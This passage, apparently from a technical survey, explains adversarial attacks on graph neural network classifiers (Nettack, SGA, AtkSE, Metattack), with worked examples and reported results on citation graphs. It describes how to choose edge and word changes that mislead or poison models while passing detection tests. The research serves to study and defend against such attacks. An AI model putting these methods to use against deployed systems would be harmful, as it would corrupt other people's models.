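Under a second test, the attacker may remove any word from a paper but may add one only if it fits the words already there. The test is based on the chance of reaching the new word by picking one of the paper's original words at random, then picking at random a word that occurs alongside it somewhere in the clean data. This chance must be more than half the highest possible value, which is the chance for a word that occurs alongside all of the paper's original words.

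The test made the changes much less conspicuous. In papers on neural networks, the words that Nettack changed most often included "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with the test, and "efforts" and "david" without it. The word "david" had not appeared in any paper in that class.

The degree test is weaker evidence that an attack will go unnoticed, because it examines the whole graph while the attack concentrates on one node. Zhu and colleagues trained random forest classifiers to recognise attacked targets from measurements of the graph around them. Using four measurements, including the target's degree and how often it lies on shortest paths, the classifiers were right 81% to 82% of the time on the three citation networks and 91% of the time on Polblogs. All the attacks were successful ones, so accuracy could differ for failed attacks.

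### Why words are easier to score

The scores are linear in X, so a word change has the same effect on them whatever other words the attacker has changed. The attacker can therefore compute the effects of all word changes together and pick the largest. They also need to run the word test only once, before the search. Neither shortcut works for edge flips, because each flip changes degrees and paths, which alters the effects of later flips.

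The calculation fixes c as the currently strongest wrong class. If a word change lifts another wrong class above c, the true surrogate loss is higher than the calculated one, so the attacker may underestimate the change's effect on the loss but never overestimates it.

Mafi and colleagues used this linearity to choose all the word changes together instead of one by one. For a single target, the best continuous change is the product of the target's row of Â², which determines how much to change each paper, and the difference between two columns of W, which determines how much to change each word. Their attack, SepAttack, rounds this to whole words by taking the largest products.

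On Cora, Mafi and colleagues' method took 5 milliseconds per target for a direct attack, compared with 352 for Nettack restricted to words. With five word changes, it misled an ordinary GCN on 23.0% of targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack. On Citeseer, the rates were 19.5% and 10.5%. The two attacks rank words by the same product as long as the strongest wrong class stays the same, so some of the difference may come from Nettack's word test, which rules out some effective words. Both attacks failed on most targets when they could change only words. Mafi and colleagues left edge changes as an open problem.

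### Results on the surrogate itself

Zügner and colleagues first measured how well Nettack misleads the model it is designed for. They used Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, and ran the experiment on five random splits of the labels. For each split, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and they drew the other twenty at random.

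When the attack could change both edges and words, around three changes made the average surrogate loss positive, which corresponds to a misclassification. Edge changes alone raised the loss more than word changes alone, and the combination worked best. A baseline that added random edges between the target and nodes of other classes performed poorly, so it matters which of those nodes the target is connected to. Influencer attacks could also succeed, but needed more changes than direct ones. Nettack still misled the surrogate when the degree and word tests were applied.

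The figure of three is an average over easy and hard targets. The average loss can be positive after three changes even if the surrogate still classifies some targets correctly, and targets with large margins probably needed more changes. The figure also describes the most favourable case for the attacker, because Nettack chose the changes using the same model it was attacking. It doesn't measure Nettack's success on other models.

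### What greedy search can miss

Nettack greedily picks the best single change at each step, but the resulting set may not be the best for the budget. In the two-triangle example, with a budget of three, greedy search adds t–x, adds t–y and deletes t–a, which leaves t with a positive margin of 0.038. Adding t–x and deleting both t–a and t–b instead gives a margin of −0.094, so the surrogate misclassifies t. Greedy search misses this set because, after t–x is added, adding t–y leaves a margin of 0.279, compared with 0.329 for a deletion. With a budget of four, it does find the best set of flips to t's edges.

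The effect of one flip can depend on another. Deleting either t–a or t–b from the clean graph lowers the margin to 0.924. But deleting both leaves t with only its self-loop, which has a weight of 1, and the margin returns to 1.000. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) reports many pairs of edges in real graphs whose joint effect was the opposite of their separate effects. In some cases each flip alone lowered the attacker's loss but the two together raised it, so a search that considers one flip at a time would reject both.

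EvA avoids this by scoring complete sets of flips. It starts with many random sets, keeps those that reduce the model's accuracy most, and combines and randomly alters them to make new ones. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack. That attack relied on gradients, and EvA can query the model it is attacking, so the result doesn't measure how much Nettack loses by choosing flips greedily. But it suggests that searching over combinations can produce stronger attacks.

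Zügner and colleagues give no bound on the gap between Nettack's result and the best possible one. A successful attack provides a set of flips that certainly misleads the surrogate, but a failed attack does not establish that the surrogate's prediction is robust, because another set within the same budget may still succeed.

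## When gradients with respect to edges can be trusted

Nettack computes the exact effect of each candidate flip. Most later attacks estimate it from a gradient instead, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every pair of nodes. Gradients also work for models with a ReLU or attention, which Nettack's update formula doesn't cover. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and an edge flip changes an entry of A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

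### Letting an edge take a fractional value

The attacker first relaxes the adjacency matrix A, letting its entries take any value between 0 and 1. An edge with a value of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the degree of each endpoint and, before normalisation, has 0.3 times the weight of a full edge. The formula softmax(Â²XW) also works with these fractional values. The structural gradient is the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to an entry of A. An undirected edge corresponds to two symmetric entries, so its gradient is the sum of their derivatives.

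A positive gradient means that raising the entry A_uv would raise the loss. This helps the attacker only if the edge is absent, because the entry of an existing edge can only be lowered. For an existing edge, the attacker needs a negative gradient. Multiplying the gradient by 1 − 2A_uv, which is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one, gives an estimate of how much flipping the edge would raise the loss. The attacker picks the flip with the highest estimate.

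*Blackknife* builds this rule into the relaxation itself. It writes the value of an edge as

w = b + (1 − 2b) f

where b is the current value, 0 or 1, and f is the fraction of the flip carried out so far. The derivative with respect to f already contains the factor 1 − 2b. *Blackknife* also doesn't rely on the first slope alone. It adjusts the fractions for all candidates in repeated small steps, computes new gradients after each step, and turns the fractions into whole flips at the end.

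### The new path and the changed degrees

A change in A_uv affects the propagation matrix in two ways. It opens or strengthens a path between u and v, and it raises the degrees of both, which weakens everything else they are linked to. For the edge's own entry in Â, the derivative is

1/√(d_u d_v) − ½ Â_uv (1/d_u + 1/d_v)

The first term is the path and the second is the effect of the degrees. Every other neighbour k of u also loses weight at a rate of Â_uk/(2d_u), and u's self-loop does so at a rate of Â_uu/d_u.

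In the two-triangle example, the target t starts with a margin of 1.000, and the attacker considers adding an edge to x in the other triangle. The slope of the margin with respect to this edge is −7/9, or −0.778. The new path contributes −4/9, and the higher degrees of t and x contribute −3/9.

When the edge between t and a is deleted, the two parts have opposite signs. Losing the path lowers the margin at a rate of 5/9, but the lower degrees give more weight to the remaining paths and raise it at a rate of 1/2. The predicted net change is only −0.056, so an attacker who ignored the change in degrees would overestimate the effect by a factor of ten. Zhu and colleagues ignore it when they analyse GradArgmax, a gradient attack on the ordinary GCN. They write the derivative as proportional to 1/√(d_u d_v), which is the path term alone, and conclude that the attack prefers nodes with few links.

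### Why the slope misses the true change

Adding t–x changes the margin by −0.448, so the gradient overstates the effect by almost three quarters. This happens because the margin's slope with respect to the edge's value flattens from −0.778 at the start of the flip to −0.234 at the end.

There are three reasons for this. First, a path can now run from t to x and back, which returns some of t's own positive score. The path uses the new edge twice, so its weight grows with the square of the edge's value and has zero slope at the start. Second, the effect of the degrees flattens, because going from a degree of 3 to 3.1 shrinks t's existing weights more than going from 3.9 to 4. Third, the new edge has a smaller weight once both its ends have a degree of 4.

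For deletions the error goes the other way. Removing t–a changes the margin by −0.076, a little more than the −0.056 that the gradient predicts. The same pattern continues as the attack goes on:

| Edges already added | Next flip | Change predicted by gradient | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | add t–x | −0.778 | −0.448 |
| none | delete t–a | −0.056 | −0.076 |
| t–x | add t–y | −0.477 | −0.273 |
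| t–x | delete t–a | −0.154 | −0.223 |
| t–x, t–y | add t–w | −0.331 | −0.183 |
| t–x, t–y | delete t–a | −0.174 | −0.241 |

An attack can tolerate errors in the estimated size of each flip's effect as long as the flips are ranked correctly. The gradient ranks them correctly in the first two rounds, but in the third it ranks adding t–w above deleting t–a, although the deletion would do more damage. After four flips, an attacker who follows the gradient reaches a margin of −0.137, while exact greedy scoring reaches −0.370. Both attacks succeed, but the gradient attack leaves less room for differences between the victim and the surrogate.

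The gradient can also have the wrong sign. When t–a and t–b are deleted in turn, the gradient after the first deletion predicts that the second will lower the margin by a further 0.065. The second deletion actually raises the margin by 0.076, returning it to 1.000.

These errors are large partly because the nodes have so few edges that a single one changes their degrees a lot. If t and x were in separate, fully connected groups of ten nodes, the gradient would predict a change of −0.175 for adding t–x, and the true change would be −0.146.

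### The 2018 comparison

Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in the loss for entries of A in a real graph. The gradient was often a poor approximation, and in some of their examples it had the wrong sign. This was their main argument for exact scoring.

The baseline for Nettack included a gradient attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method common in attacks on image classifiers, adapted to add or remove only whole edges. After direct attacks, a retrained GCN still classified 3% of targets correctly on Cora-ML, compared with 1% after Nettack. On Citeseer the figures were 7% and 2%. The gap was much wider on Polblogs, at 41% and 6%, and there the gradient attack did worse than adding random edges to nodes of the other class, which left 36% correct.

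Polblogs nodes have 27 neighbours on average, so a lack of links can't explain the result there. The cause may be the budget, which was the target's degree plus two. A typical attack on Polblogs therefore made many more flips than one on a citation network, and errors in ranking had more chances to add up. This is only a guess, since Zügner and colleagues did not examine the cause.

### SGA: gradients on a small subgraph

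The case for gradients is stronger on large graphs. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, designed the Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) for targeted attacks on graphs that are too big for Nettack. It works as follows:

1. Train SGC with two rounds of averaging on the clean graph, and find the target's runner-up class, which is the wrong class with the highest score.
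2. Cut out the subgraph of nodes within two steps of the target. Every node keeps the degree it had in the full graph, so the target's scores don't change.
3. List the nodes of the runner-up class as possible false neighbours, and keep only the Δ nodes whose edges to the target have the largest gradients.
4. Compute the gradient of ln Z_tc − ln Z_ty for the edges in the subgraph and for the candidate edges, where c is the runner-up class and y the true one. Divide the scores by 5 before the softmax.
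5. Multiply each gradient by 1 − 2A_uv and flip the edge with the highest result.
6. If a new edge brings more nodes within two steps of the target, add them and the edges that bring them into range to the subgraph. Then repeat from step 4 until the budget runs out.

Step 6 limits the error from curvature, because each gradient is used to estimate the effect of only the next flip. GradArgmax instead computes its gradients once, on the clean graph, and uses them to choose every flip in the budget.

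On Pubmed, a direct attack took SGA 0.020 seconds per target and Nettack 39.5 seconds. An influencer attack took SGA 0.021 seconds and Nettack 121 seconds. These times exclude training the surrogate, which both attacks need. SGA also attacked the Reddit graph, which has 11.7 million edges, in about 12 seconds per target. Nettack could not finish on that graph.

SGA is fast because it considers so few flips, and the gradient itself explains little of this speed. A version of GradArgmax that computed gradients for every pair of nodes, including those without an edge, took 13.9 seconds on Pubmed and needed 1.5 gigabytes to store the matrix. On Reddit it ran out of memory. Li and colleagues estimated SGA's speed advantage over Nettack from only the number of candidates and the size of the neighbourhood. For direct attacks on Citeseer, they estimated a factor of 134 and measured a factor of 120.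 Exact scoring limited to the same candidates would probably be fast too.

SGA's shortcuts weaken its attacks only slightly. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 targets per graph, with a budget equal to each target's degree, and retrained SGC on the changed graphs. The table shows the percentage of targets that SGC still classified correctly after direct attacks.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
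|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.8 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| GradArgmax | 12.2 | 25.2 | 14.8 |
| Nettack | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| SGA | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

SGA has a small advantage because only Nettack had to pass its degree test. Even so, repeated gradients on a well-chosen set of candidates seem nearly as good as exact scores when the victim has the same architecture as the surrogate. The results on other architectures were also close.

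### Whether overconfidence makes the gradient vanish

Dividing the scores by 5 makes the probabilities less extreme. Trained networks tend to be overconfident, with a probability near 1 for the predicted class and near 0 for all others. Li and colleagues justified the division by arguing that such overconfidence sends ln Z_tc to minus infinity and ln Z_ty to zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack becomes less effective.

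This argument fails in exact arithmetic for the loss that SGA uses. That loss is a difference of log-probabilities, so the softmax cancels and leaves S_tc − S_ty, which contains no probabilities that could approach 0 or 1. Dividing the scores by 5 divides the loss and every gradient by 5, so the order of the candidates stays the same and SGA would choose the same flips.

Rounding can still make the gradient disappear if the code computes the probabilities first and then takes their logarithms. With 32-bit numbers, Z_ty rounds to 1 once the true class's score leads by about 17, and the gradient of its logarithm disappears. ln Z_tc then supplies the whole gradient, because it falls at the same rate as the true class's score rises. The runner-up's probability, Z_tc, rounds to zero only at a lead of around 100, but some code replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, which can make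 the gradient disappear much earlier. Dividing the scores by 5 would help in such cases, and so would using the scores directly instead of the probabilities.

The cross-entropy loss, −ln Z_ty, does saturate. As Zhu and colleagues note, its derivative with respect to the scores is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If there are two classes and the true one leads by 10, the derivative is about 0.00005 in magnitude. Dividing the scores by 5 reduces the lead to 2 and increases the derivative with respect to the original scores to 0.024, roughly 500 times larger.

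A small gradient is not necessarily misleading. With one target node and two classes, saturation shrinks the gradients of all edges by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. With more classes, dividing the scores changes how much each wrong class counts, which can change the ranking. Saturation does the most harm when the attacker sums the cross-entropy of many nodes. Nodes that the model classifies confidently and correctly then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while nodes that it already misclassifies contribute a lot. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that attacks using cross-entropy made poor use of their budget for this reason, even with a gradient-free search method.

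Li and colleagues listed the division by 5 as one possible reason SGA beat GradArgmax, but they did not run SGA without it. The two attacks also differ in their loss, their candidates and how often they compute gradients, and any of these could explain the gap.

### Averaging the slope over the whole flip

If the slope changes during a flip, the attacker can sample it at several points. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* as part of AtkSE, an attack that poisons training to lower accuracy across the whole graph. They first plotted the gradient for four example edges as each edge's value went from 0 to 1. The gradient at the edge's current value was higher than the average over that interval for three edges and lower for the fourth.

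AtkSE uses the ordinary gradient to shortlist 64 flips. It then sets each of these edges to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, computes the gradient at each value without retraining, and takes the average. For adding t–x in the two-triangle example, the average is −0.396, which is much closer to the true value of −0.448 than the ordinary gradient of −0.778.

With the weights fixed, the average slope over the full interval is the loss with the edge minus the loss without it. Evaluating the loss at both ends therefore gives an attacker exactly what AtkSE approximates. On the linearised surrogate, this takes very little computation with Nettack's formula. On other models, sampling the gradient can save some work because AtkSE changes 16 candidates at a time and obtains all their slopes together, though this introduces a small error when two of them share a node.

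Liu and colleagues also looked at two errors that exact scoring would not remove. They retrained the surrogate 500 times from different starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, and flipping the second edge did more damage. But their ranges overlapped, so a single training run could put the edges in the wrong order. In a second test, on Citeseer, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the features of an edge's two ends and their neighbours. The noise barely affected classification, but the edge's gradient fluctuated visibly.

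AtkSE reduces the first error by adding 0.8 times the previous round's gradient to the new one, and the second by averaging over five noisy copies of the features. With a budget of 5% of the edges, it lowered accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points more than the strongest version of Metattack, averaged over four graphs and two victim models. On Cora, for example, a GCN's accuracy was 73.7% after AtkSE and 75.8% after Metattack.

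Removing the three corrections one at a time raised the victims' accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for sampling over the flip, 0.9 for the gradients from earlier rounds and 0.5 for the noisy copies. Many of the individual differences were no larger than the variation between runs, but the surrogate's random starting weights seem to have mattered about as much as the curvature.

*Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) treats the dependence of gradients on architecture and starting weights as a general problem for surrogates. For a linearised surrogate with a single matrix W and weight decay, the training loss has only one minimum, so full training should give almost the same gradients whatever the starting weights. The dependence on architecture remains, since a model with a ReLU has different slopes.

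### More recent measurements

The problem also occurs without linearisation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues studied an ordinary two-layer GCN on Cora-ML. For each node, they sampled pairs of possible flips that shared that node and compared the gradients with the actual losses. Every node had several cases in which the gradient pointed the wrong way or two flips interacted as in the reversals described earlier. This happened with both cross-entropy and a margin-based loss. The researchers describe such cases as not rare, but don't report what fraction of all flips is affected.

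They also gave more computing power to PRBCD, a gradient attack that works on random blocks of the adjacency matrix. Increasing the block size from 500 entries to 4 million did not noticeably improve the attack, and neither did running more steps, while their own search kept improving with more resources. They suspect that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) report more favourable evidence in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*. They compared first-order estimates of the effects of edge flips with the effects after further training on the changed graph. In a four-layer GCN on Cora, the correlation between predicted and actual effects reached 0.95 for single flips. When they inserted 100 edges at once, the correlation for validation loss was still 0.84, though the predictions became less accurate as the number of inserted edges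 grew.

An attacker can choose the wrong flip even when predicted changes correlate highly with true ones. In the two-triangle table, the six pairs of predicted and true changes have a correlation of 0.90, but following the gradient still leads to the wrong flip in the third round. Heo and colleagues also measured effects on totals or averages over many nodes, where errors for individual nodes can partly cancel. Their results support using gradients to shortlist flips, or to choose many flips whose exact order doesn't matter much.

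Some attacks need to know the size of each flip's effect, not just how the flips rank. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an attack on a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The attack uses the gradient to predict which flips would change the predicted class and tries to avoid them. In the third round of the two-triangle example, t has a margin of 0.279, and the gradient predicts that adding t–w will change it by −0.331. The attacker would reject this flip because the predicted margin is negative, but the true margin would be 0.095, so t would keep its class.

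The estimates of Heo and colleagues consist of the structural gradient with the weights held fixed and the effect of an edge flip on the weights the model learns. On Cora, these two parts were of similar size but only weakly correlated, so for a poisoning attack even a perfect score computed with fixed weights would miss much of a flip's effect.

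## Using the surrogate to corrupt training

A poisoning attacker needs edge flips that still do damage after the victim model has trained on them. Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, on the assumption that retraining won't undo the damage. Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann's untargeted attack, instead includes training in the search by working out how each flip would change the weights that the surrogate learns.

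Metattack uses the meta-gradient, the derivative of the attacker's loss after training with respect to an entry of the adjacency matrix A. The name comes from meta-learning, where researchers use these derivatives to tune training settings such as the initial weights. Metattack treats the graph as one of these settings and tunes it to make the trained model worse.

### Metattack step by step

The attacker wants the victim to misclassify unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their true classes. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. Meta-Train maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the reasoning that a model with a high training error probably does badly elsewhere too. Meta-Self, the stronger version overall, predicts the missing labels and maximises the loss on the unlabelled nodes as if those predictions were correct. It works as follows:

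1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph, predict the class of every unlabelled node, and keep these predictions for the whole attack.
2. Start again from random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps of gradient descent, using only the real labels.
3. Compute the trained surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the predicted labels.
4. Backpropagate through all 100 training steps to get the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
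5. Reverse its sign for existing edges, as with an ordinary structural gradient.
6. Flip the pair with the highest value that passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without edges.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

A budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML allows 399 flips. The attacker trains the surrogate once for each flip, and so backpropagates through nearly 40,000 training steps in total.

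### The two terms of the meta-gradient

Let L be the attacker's loss and W the weights at the end of training. The chain rule splits the meta-gradient into two terms:

dL/dA_uv = ∂L/∂A_uv + Σ_ij (∂L/∂W_ij) (dW_ij/dA_uv)

The direct term, ∂L/∂A_uv, is the ordinary structural gradient with the weights held fixed. The sum is the training term. It measures how the edge changes each learned weight and how that weight affects the loss. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of α, the weights change by

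W_{t+1} = W_t − α ∇_W L_train(A, W_t)

and their dependence on the edge therefore builds up as

dW_{t+1}/dA_uv = dW_t/dA_uv − α · d/dA_uv [ ∇_W L_train(A, W_t) ]

The random starting weights don't depend on the graph, so this derivative starts at zero. From the second step on, the edge affects the training gradient both directly and through the weights W_t, which already depend on the edge.

The two-triangle example shows how much the training term can matter. Suppose each node has one feature, +1 for t, a and b and −1 for x, y and w, and only t and x are labelled. The surrogate needs only one weight, θ, which multiplies a node's averaged feature to give its score. One training step from θ = 0 makes θ proportional to the difference between the averaged features of t and x. With a suitable learning rate, θ is 1 on the clean graph and every node has a margin of 1.000.

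Adding the edge t–x changes the averaged features of t and x to 0.552 and −0.552, so retraining gives θ = 0.552. The unlabelled node a would have a margin of 0.804 if θ had stayed at 1, but its margin after retraining is 0.443. Retraining also lowers the margins of nodes that have no connection to the false edge. If the graph contained a third triangle of unlabelled nodes with the feature +1, their averaged features would stay the same, but their margins would fall to 0.552.

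With a single weight, this can shrink margins but cannot change any predicted class, because θ stays positive. A real surrogate has thousands of weights, and a flip changes them by different amounts, so it can change predictions throughout the graph.

### Why a single weight matrix makes this cheaper

For the linearised surrogate, the gradient that drives training has a simple form:

∇_W L_train = X̄_Lᵀ (Z_L − Y_L)

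Here X̄_L contains the rows of Â²X for labelled nodes, Z_L contains their predicted probabilities, and Y_L has a 1 for each node's known class and 0 elsewhere. The graph affects training only through X̄_L, which stays the same for all 100 steps of a round. An attacker can therefore add up the derivatives with respect to Â²X during backpropagation and convert the total into derivatives for edges once, at the end of the round. In an ordinary GCN, Â also multiplies the hidden values, which change at every step, so each step needs its own passes through the graph.

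A single matrix also saves memory, because backpropagation needs the weights from every training step. On Cora, 100 copies of W take about 1.0 million numbers, compared with 2.3 million for W₁ and W₂. The gradient for every pair of nodes takes more memory than the weights. Zügner and Günnemann give the memory use as O(N² + T·P) and the running time per flip as O(T·N²), for N nodes, T training steps and P weights. They estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle about 20,000 nodes.

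Zügner and Günnemann also tested approximations that need less computation. The first-order version retrains the surrogate in every round but drops the training term. Another treats the weights at each training step as constants and sums the loss's gradients with respect to the graph structure over all the steps, which avoids second derivatives and the need to store each step's weights. A-Meta-Train does this with the loss on the labelled nodes, and A-Meta-Both averages that loss with the one on predicted labels. Zügner and Günnemann acknowledge that this sum has no direct connection to the exact formula, but justify it as the direction that increases the loss most, on average, during training.

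### Results with 5% of the edges changed

In the main experiment, 10% of the nodes had labels. Zügner and Günnemann ran each attack on five random splits and trained every victim ten times on each changed graph. They compared the attacks with DICE, a baseline that randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes. DICE uses the true class of every node, so it has more information than Metattack. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each victim misclassified.

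| Attack | Cora-ML: GCN | CLN | DeepWalk | Citeseer: GCN | CLN | DeepWalk | Polblogs: GCN | CLN | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.6 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 34.8 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.8 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 34.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 32.7 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
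| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 19.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 19.8 | 16.5 | 21.5 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.5 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 20.3 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 59.0 |

Meta-Self raised the GCN's error by almost half on Cora-ML. On Citeseer, it made both the GCN and CLN less accurate than a logistic regression that ignored the citations and used only the words. The first-order version barely affected the GCN on the two citation networks and did less damage than random DICE changes on all three graphs. This version uses the same surrogate and also retrains it in every round, so Metattack's strength seems to come from the training term.

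Meta-Train did more damage than Meta-Self to CLN on Cora-ML and Polblogs, and A-Meta-Both did slightly more to DeepWalk on Cora-ML. Results varied most for DeepWalk. Meta-Self raised DeepWalk's error on Polblogs from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. On Citeseer it had no effect, while DICE raised the error by more than four points.

Zügner and Günnemann also adapted Nettack to this task by targeting a random unlabelled node with each flip. It finished within three days only on Citeseer, where it raised the error rates to 31.9% for the GCN, 30.2% for CLN and 41.2% for DeepWalk. Although Nettack keeps the weights fixed, it had more than half of Meta-Self's effect on the GCN and was the strongest attack on DeepWalk.

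Having to guess the missing labels did little to weaken the attack. With the true labels, Metattack raised the GCN's error to 34.2% on Citeseer and 21.0% on Cora-ML, no higher than with predicted labels. The number of edges the attacker could change mattered much more. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 17.0%. With 10% changed, Meta-Self raised it to 34.5% and Meta-Train to 37.3%.

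The number of training steps had a less consistent effect. With 10 steps instead of 100, Meta-Self was weaker against the GCN on Citeseer (29.9%) and Polblogs (17.4%), but stronger on Cora-ML (29.7%). The surrogate is only partly trained after 10 steps, so simulating training more accurately doesn't always give a better attack on another model.

### Swapping the weights

To find out where the harm lies, Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed. They then tested each set on both graphs, with these accuracies:

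| | Clean graph | Corrupted graph |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained on the clean graph | 85% | 83% |
| Weights trained on the corrupted graph | 52% | 40% |

Changing a quarter of the edges lowers accuracy by only 2 points when the weights are clean, whereas corrupted weights lower it by 33 points even when every false edge is gone. Most of the harm therefore comes from what the model learned during training. A defender who removed the false edges after training, without retraining the model, would recover only 12 of the 45 lost points.

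This also explains the weakness of the first-order version, which selects edges that cause errors under the current weights without accounting for their effect on training. But the test doesn't show that a GCN with clean weights is safe from edge changes in general, because Metattack selected these edges for their effect after training, and an evasion attack would select different ones.

### Insertions, deletions and labelled nodes

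About four in five of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML were insertions. Edges added between different classes made up 71.4% of all changes, and edges deleted within a class made up 15.3%. The rest did the opposite, with 9.4% adding edges within a class and 3.9% deleting edges between classes. DICE only adds edges between classes and deletes edges within them, yet it does far less damage, so the classes of the two nodes can't explain why Metattack's edges are so harmful. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the new edges with ordinary ones by the degrees of their nodes, the distance between those nodes before the attack and the number of shortest paths through each edge. They found no clear difference and left the question open.

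Later work found that the position of the changed edges relative to the labelled nodes matters a great deal. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran Metattack on Cora with 10% of the nodes in the training set and 5% of the edges changed. Of the 253 edges added or removed, 238 were between a training node and a node outside the training set, 13 were between two training nodes, and only 2 involved no training node.

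The formula for the training gradient suggests why, since an edge can change the learned weights only by changing X̄_L, the averaged words of the labelled nodes. In the two-triangle example, adding t–x gives nodes from the other triangle a total weight of 0.269 in t's average, but only 0.072 in the average of t's neighbour a. The edge is therefore much more useful for corrupting training when t is the labelled node than when a is.

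Yoon, In and colleagues confirmed this in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) by measuring the two terms separately on Citeseer. The direct term was about the same size for all kinds of node pairs, while the training term was much larger for pairs that included a labelled node. When they fixed the surrogate's weights, the flips spread out over the graph, but the attack became much weaker. These results contradict the analysis of Metattack by Zhu and colleagues, who treated the weights' response to an edge as a constant and concluded that Metattack prefers the same kinds of edges as Nettack.

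How concentrated the flips are depends on how many nodes have labels. When half of Cora's nodes were in the training set, Li, Liu and colleagues found the flips spread almost evenly. With 90% in the training set, pairs of test nodes received about nine times their proportional share of the flips. A single false edge has little influence on weights learned from thousands of nodes, so the direct term becomes more important. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the attack lowered accuracy by 12 points when 10% of the nodes were in the training set, by 4 points at 50% and by 14 points at 90%.

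Li, Liu and colleagues also made the false edges between training and test nodes one-way. The attack was stronger than the original when only the training nodes received information through these edges, and much weaker when only the test nodes did. The researchers retrained the victim each time in this experiment, and the results agree with the weight-swapping test.

An attack that concentrates on particular labelled nodes depends on the victim training on those same nodes. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, tested this on Cora by training a GCN on the validation nodes instead. This raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 81.2% with 10% of the edges changed, and from 55.9% to 80.5% with 20% changed. In practice, an attacker might know which nodes have labels but not which of them the victim was trained on.

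Zhan and Pei designed BBGA to avoid this dependence by spreading its flips over the graph, and it also works without real labels. But when Yoon and colleagues tested it with 5% of the edges changed, it lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 83.6% to 82.7%, while Metattack lowered it to 76.9%. Yoon and colleagues' own attack, Metacon, keeps the meta-gradient but also trains the surrogate with a loss on the unlabelled nodes, so that edges far from labelled nodes can affect the weights too. It lowered accuracy to 75.3%, slightly further than Metattack.

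### Attacking from part of the graph

Zügner and Günnemann also tested an attacker who sees only 30% of the nodes. They took the labelled nodes and added random neighbours until they had a subgraph of that size, ran Metattack on it, and copied the edge flips into the full graph. With 10% of the edges changed, the GCN's error on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for an attacker who saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, the GCN's error rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, although CLN's rose from 28.3% to 31.4%.

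The subgraph contained every labelled node, so access to the most sensitive part of the graph was not enough for a strong attack. This may be partly because the attacker had fewer nodes to choose from as false neighbours. It is unclear whether the 10% refers to the edges of the subgraph or of the full graph. If it means the subgraph's edges, the attacker made far fewer changes.

### Later tests

Yoon and colleagues (2024) also measured how Metattack affects other architectures. With 5% of the edges changed on Cora, it lowered accuracy by 6.7 points for a GCN, 5.1 for GAT and 3.4 for GraphSAGE. On Polblogs the drops were 18.4, 14.0 and 8.5 points. The damage was smaller for the models that resemble the surrogate less.

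The same experiments cast doubt on some claimed improvements. AtkSE, which had beaten Metattack in its designers' own tests, did worse than Metattack against a GCN on all four graphs. The GCN's accuracy was 79.5% under AtkSE and 76.9% under Metattack on Cora, and 72.0% and 65.9% respectively on Citeseer. GraD, which changes the attack loss to concentrate on nodes that the model still classifies correctly, performed about as well as Metattack on three of the graphs and slightly better on Polblogs. Yoon and colleagues used the published code and settings for each attack, so the rankings seem to depend on details of the experiment.

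Metattack remains a standard test. *RGDM* (2026), a paper on a defence that generates additional graph structure, uses Metattack as its untargeted poisoning attack and reports that changing 5% of the edges lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.6%. However, Ngo and colleagues' 453,000 experiments in 2026 covered only attacks on individual nodes, so they don't show whether Metattack's results hold up.

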